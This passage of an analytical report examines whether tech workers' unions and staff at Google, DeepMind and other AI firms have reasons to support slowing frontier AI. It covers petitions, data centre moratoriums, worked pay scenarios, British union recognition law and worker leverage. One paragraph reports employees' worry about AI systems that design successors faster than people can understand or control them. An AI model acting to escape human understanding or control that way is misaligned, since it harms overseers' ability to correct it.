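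*Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported that more than 550 employees had signed by 21 November, and that parents and teachers had protested outside Google offices in six cities. A Google spokesperson said the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback. The controls are due to start in early 2027, so Google has time to change them. This request is easier to meet than giving up a Pentagon contract, because it involves adding a setting that many of Google's customers want.

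### The Tech Workers Coalition and AI at work

TWC has no single employer to petition, so its main AI project is a set of materials for workers anywhere. In December 2025 it announced workersdecide.tech, a website for people whose employers are pushing them to use generative AI. TWC members built it with organisers from several other groups, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the union of technology staff at the *New York Times*, and Turkopticon, which organises workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Together, the organisers called themselves the AI Chaos Prevention Committee.

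The Tech Workers Coalition's *workersdecide.tech* (2025) advises workers who dislike an AI rollout to organise around it, starting by talking to colleagues. It suggests demands, tactics and ways to win support from people with different opinions of AI. According to ArnoldIT's *Yes, There Is an AI Protest Group* (2026), the site also has an "inquiry toolkit" that helps workers gather information about their jobs and decide what they want to change. The aim is for workers, rather than managers, to choose the tools workers use. A team could use the advice to reject an AI tool or negotiate better terms for using it.

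TWC's announcement calls generative AI a bubble and blames it for environmental damage, misinformation and worse products. It also doubts that the technology is very capable, saying that TWC's "experience so far has not been that AI is capable of" replacing workers. It argues that employers mainly use the threat of replacement to hold down wages and speed up work.

The second claim could be true even if the first is wrong, and the first looks increasingly doubtful. TechSpot reported that Oracle acknowledged AI had contributed to a reduction of 21,000 jobs, and that Jack Dorsey cited gains from AI when Block cut over 4,000 jobs. Executives may prefer blaming AI to admitting they hired too many people, so these statements do not establish how many jobs AI has replaced. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI cannot do the work.

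TWC's scepticism may also make it less receptive to the main argument for a slowdown. Most people who want to pause frontier training worry that future models will be too capable for anyone to control. Someone who thinks AI is an overhyped product that bosses force on their staff has good reasons to resist it at work, but much less reason to share that worry.

### Has either group called for a slowdown?

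The AWU and TWC statements and campaign pages described here, and the press coverage of them, contain no call to pause frontier training and no position on superintelligence or the risk of human extinction. Either group may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, and TWC's local chapters and members speak for themselves. The lack of a statement does not mean that either group opposes a slowdown. AWU is small and has many disputes with Google that are more immediate.

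The two groups have also stayed out of the main national campaign against data centres. The environmental group Food & Water Watch organised two letters asking Congress for a moratorium on new ones. None of AWU, TWC or the CWA signed the first, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), or the second, published in June (Food & Water Watch, 2026). More than 520 organisations signed the second, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Most were environmental, religious or local groups, so the absence of two technology workers' organisations is not very surprising.

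Some unions have gone further. A local branch of the American Federation of Government Employees signed the June letter. The AAUP, which represents university teachers, backs a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt new AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. The sponsors want to "slow down the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. A union can therefore support something close to a slowdown without abandoning its usual concerns, although university teachers do not depend on an AI company for their wages.

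The demands of AWU and TWC amount to "slowing AI" in only one of the three senses, restricting particular uses. Their statements on war and surveillance, the schools petition and TWC's campaign against compulsory AI tools all seek such restrictions. AWU's demands on severance and layoffs do not slow AI in any sense.

These restrictions on use would hardly slow training, though restrictions that made AI much less profitable could. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so giving up a military contract worth $1 billion a year would cost it about 0.25% of its revenue and barely affect what Google can spend on new models. Developers could lose far more if workers across many industries refused to use AI tools, but TWC's materials leave that choice to each workplace.

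Some employees of AI companies have spoken publicly about the pace of development without going through a union. In July 2026, staff from several rival companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" AI. They were most worried about systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

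## Do pay and job security point towards a slowdown or away from it?

A slowdown would help workers whose jobs AI could soon do and hurt those who earn their living from the AI boom. Many technology workers are in both groups. For them, the answer depends on the form of their pay and on whether the slowdown covers one company or all of them.

### A one-year halt and four workers

Suppose developers stopped training more capable models for a year but kept selling their existing ones. The reasoning below is not a forecast, and its percentages are assumptions unless they come from a source.

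A rater who works 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435 a week. During a year-long halt on new models, Google would still want ratings of search results and its current chatbots, but rating for new models would stop. If the rater lost half their hours, they would lose $217.50 a week, or $11,310 over the year, probably without severance. The halt might give them an extra year before an automatic system took over, but that is a poor trade if current models can already do the job.

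Suppose a Google engineer earns $300,000 a year, including $120,000 in shares, and would lose the full $300,000 if AI replaced her. If the halt cut Alphabet's share price by 20%, it would cost her $24,000, so it would pay off if it made her at least 8 percentage points more likely to keep her job for the year. If she also held $400,000 of shares from earlier years, her loss would rise to $104,000 and the break-even point to about 35 points. Two engineers with the same risk of replacement could therefore disagree about a halt because only one of them has sold her shares.

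A DeepMind researcher would probably stay employed, since the lab could move him to safety or product work and has not had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. Demand for his particular skill would fall somewhat, but he would have more time before AI takes over research, provided the halt slows that too.

The electrician has the least to gain from a slowdown. Data centres provide at least half the working hours of Local 26, an electricians' union branch in the Washington area, according to *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026). If companies cancelled a fifth of that work, the average member would lose about 10% of her hours. She would gain almost no job security in return, because today's AI threatens little of what electricians do.

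The results change with the number of companies that stop.

| Worker | Only Google halts | Every developer halts |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Can look for similar work on rivals' models | Has no rival project to move to |
| Google engineer | Google falls behind, and rivals' models could still replace her | Google keeps its place, though investors may value the whole industry less |
| DeepMind researcher | Rivals would hire him, but they would also keep automating research | Gets fewer outside offers but more time |
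| Electrician | Other companies keep building | Could lose much more work |

A halt by Google alone would give none of the four much extra time, because rivals would keep building the models that could replace them. An engineer worried about her job could reasonably oppose a halt at Google alone but support one that every developer had to join. This is awkward for a union like AWU, whose main target is a single employer. It can ask Google to stop, but its members would benefit more from a law or an international agreement.

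### Where the interests fit

Fear of being replaced by AI is the most obvious way job security could lead workers to support a slowdown, and that fear is growing. Bansal reported that technology companies had laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and some former Oracle staff said they had trained AI systems before losing their jobs. The American union UE warned in *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit* (2026) that mass unemployment would drive down wages and weaken unions even in workplaces that do not use AI. If so, a union has reason to care about the pace of AI even when AI does not directly threaten its own members' jobs.

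UE did not ask for a halt, however. It called for public and worker control of AI, which it hopes could shorten the working day without cutting pay. A union with that aim wants AI to make work more productive, and might see a slowdown as delaying those benefits.

Protection for staff who refuse work or speak out is a firmer common interest. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred researchers from sharing negative opinions about the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause. The lab's organisers have also asked for stronger whistleblower protections, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. An engineer who thought a training run was too dangerous would need the same protections as one who objected to a weapons contract,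 and so would anyone who knew that a company was secretly breaking a halt.

Unions and advocates of a pause have also lobbied together. In a 2026 letter, the AFL-CIO, the CWA and other groups urged Congress to set minimum protections for workers affected by AI and to leave states free to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, added its name to the 2026 letter after it was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories all opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

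### Where they conflict

Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many workers' finances depend on AI's success. Google's staff have an especially direct stake. Alphabet was worth $4.3 trillion when they delivered their job security petition in July, according to TechSpot.

The petition could weaken their interest in a slowdown. If the engineer in the example had six months' guaranteed severance at full pay, losing her job would cost her $150,000 instead of $300,000. A halt that cost her $24,000 would then have to improve her chances of keeping the job by 16 percentage points instead of 8 to be worth it to her. Severance would also make it more expensive for Google to replace her, which might delay her replacement a little but would not slow the training of the model that replaces her.

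Building trades unions have campaigned against moratoriums and other limits on data centres in several states, and they often defend projects at council meetings where nobody else will. Levy reports that Boilermakers Local 154 in Pennsylvania went four years without recruiting an apprentice and is now assembling a class of more than 200. The alternatives to data centre work are also poor. Mills Rodrigo notes that private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centres, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026.

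Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his union backed a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a fair point about one union acting alone, since non-union workers do about two-thirds of American commercial construction. But he also said his members work on over 90% of the country's data centre projects. If the main construction unions refused this work together, they could probably delay a lot of it. These unions have more control over the supply of computing power than any union of programmers, but they also have the strongest financial reason not to use that control.

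### Senator Sanders's proposals

Bernie Sanders has tried to turn fear for jobs into support for a slowdown. Besides his bill to halt new data centres, he has called for a pause on AI development until there are safety nets for displaced workers. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) joined him at a press conference to renew this call. Wilkins reports in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* that Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous".

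Appearing beside Sanders did not commit them to his bill. Weingarten said over the summer that the AFT does not support a national moratorium on data centres. The AFT runs an AI training programme for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Wilkins puts the companies' funding at $23 million. The AFL-CIO's leaders have been reluctant to side with opponents of data centres because its member unions disagree.

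The disagreement became public in August, when Don Slaiman of Local 26, an electricians' union, defended data centres in the *New York Times*. Tyler Turner, president of a union for office and professional employees, replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Each argued for what would help his own members, since electricians build data centres and office workers might lose their jobs to the AI models that run there.

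Under Sanders's condition for ending a pause, Congress could address much of the labour case for stopping by passing generous unemployment insurance and retraining, even if nobody had learned how to control more capable models. People who want a pause for safety reasons could then lose most of their union allies.

### The DeepMind union drive

DeepMind's London staff are a better test than AWU of what organised AI workers would ask for, because they help build frontier models and have a realistic route to union recognition under British law.

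The organisers did not start with pay. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an employee said that staff were paid well and that much of the interest in organising came after Google dropped its pledge against weapons work. The organisers want Google to end Israeli and US military use of its AI, restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The employee also listed "assurances over automation-led redundancies" among the subjects for negotiation, but none of these demands would delay a model.

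Google AI workers have threatened a "research strike", in which they would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They would keep making minor updates to avoid detection. If enough researchers took part, this would slow frontier development, but only at Google. The strike would be a way to win demands other than a slowdown, so the strikers would presumably return to full speed once Google agreed to them.

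DeepMind workers who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union separate from AWU's parent, the CWA, voted on whether to request recognition. Of those who voted, 98% were in favour. Neither the union's announcement nor the press coverage gave a membership total, so the result does not show how many of DeepMind's staff want a union. Several headlines in May 2026 misleadingly said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) includes Google's statement that there had been "no vote to unionize".

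The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google for recognition on 5 May. Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. The CWU's John Chadfield said management had treated the talks as box-ticking, while Google said it had acted in good faith.

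The unions applied under new, easier rules. A government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), says that since 6 April unions no longer have to show that most of the workforce is likely to support recognition. They need only a majority of the votes cast. Under the old rules, they also needed 40% of the whole group to vote in favour. In a group of 1,000, that meant at least 400 votes, but now 151 would be enough if 300 people voted.

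Bot Mutiny puts the group at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200, which she also gives as the size of the London office. At the beginning of December 2026 the ballot had not taken place, nobody had published a date for it, and DeepMind had no recognised union. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has separately agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new right of access to workplaces.

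Winning the ballot might not get the organisers what they want. Alliance News reported that Google described the request it rejected as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Google's lawyers now argue that staff could not use recognition to negotiate over contracts and technologies. They are probably right, because British law limits compulsory bargaining to those three subjects unless the two sides agree to add more. In *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, a page for a wider campaign among Google's UK staff, Unite also asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

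Under Google's interpretation, the company could refuse to discuss military work, the ethics body and perhaps even redundancies caused by automation. Bargaining over the pace of training would be even harder. A recognised union could try to gain a say over these subjects by making concessions on pay or threatening to strike, but either approach would depend on its leverage.

### How much leverage do AI workers have?

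In May 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign Pentagon contracts, but he doubted that they could stop those employers from automating AI research. The first claim seems to overstate their influence, since Google signed its classified deal despite its employees' letter. The second is more persuasive, because a company that expects to win the race by automating research would give up far more by stopping than the revenue from one contract.

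JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who wrote *Against Tech Oligarchy*, are gloomier about technology workers in general. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they argue that AI has eroded workers' power and that workers can rebuild it only through struggles at work. Tan told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that programmers used to have power because they could easily leave for another job, so employers gave them perks and discretion to keep them. From 2022, higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend on staff, and many employers also turned against their workers' politics.

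DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that their position is different because the lab could not easily replace them. Liguori went further and said that AI companies "cannot afford strikes". Both accounts could be right, because an ordinary programmer can have less power than in 2021 while a small group of frontier researchers has more.

The researchers' advantage may not last. Lovely argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to replace them with computer chips. He wrote in May that there was growing talk of reaching that point in 2026, though he expected it to take longer. Organising is slow, and the DeepMind unions needed about six months to get from their first letter to an application for a ballot.

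The threat of automation gives researchers a selfish reason to want a slowdown, because it would keep them hard to replace for longer. Some DeepMind employees make part of this argument. They told Steinhorn that staff should unionise before companies claim that AI can do their jobs, but they have not asked for the automation itself to slow down. Management has an incentive to automate research sooner, and a credible strike threat would strengthen it.

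### Should worried staff organise or leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. The letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, advised safety-minded staff to quit. Some had already left, including Joe Benton, who moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent evaluator. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

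Resignations make organising harder. Suppose 500 people vote at DeepMind and the union wins by 270 to 230. If 40 of its supporters had resigned before the ballot, the vote would have been tied and the union would have lost. The people most willing to resign over safety or ethics are also likely to be among the most committed organisers.

Leaving still makes more sense for someone whose main aim is a slowdown. The DeepMind unions are not asking for one, and Google would not have to discuss it if they did. A researcher who leaves deprives the lab of scarce skills, at least until it finds a replacement, and can then work on evaluations or legislation that apply to every company. Someone who wants a right to refuse military work has more reason to stay, because employees can win that right at a single company.

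Liguori did both. She took part in the union drive before she resigned, and her campaign afterwards put the lifelong gagging clause under pressure.
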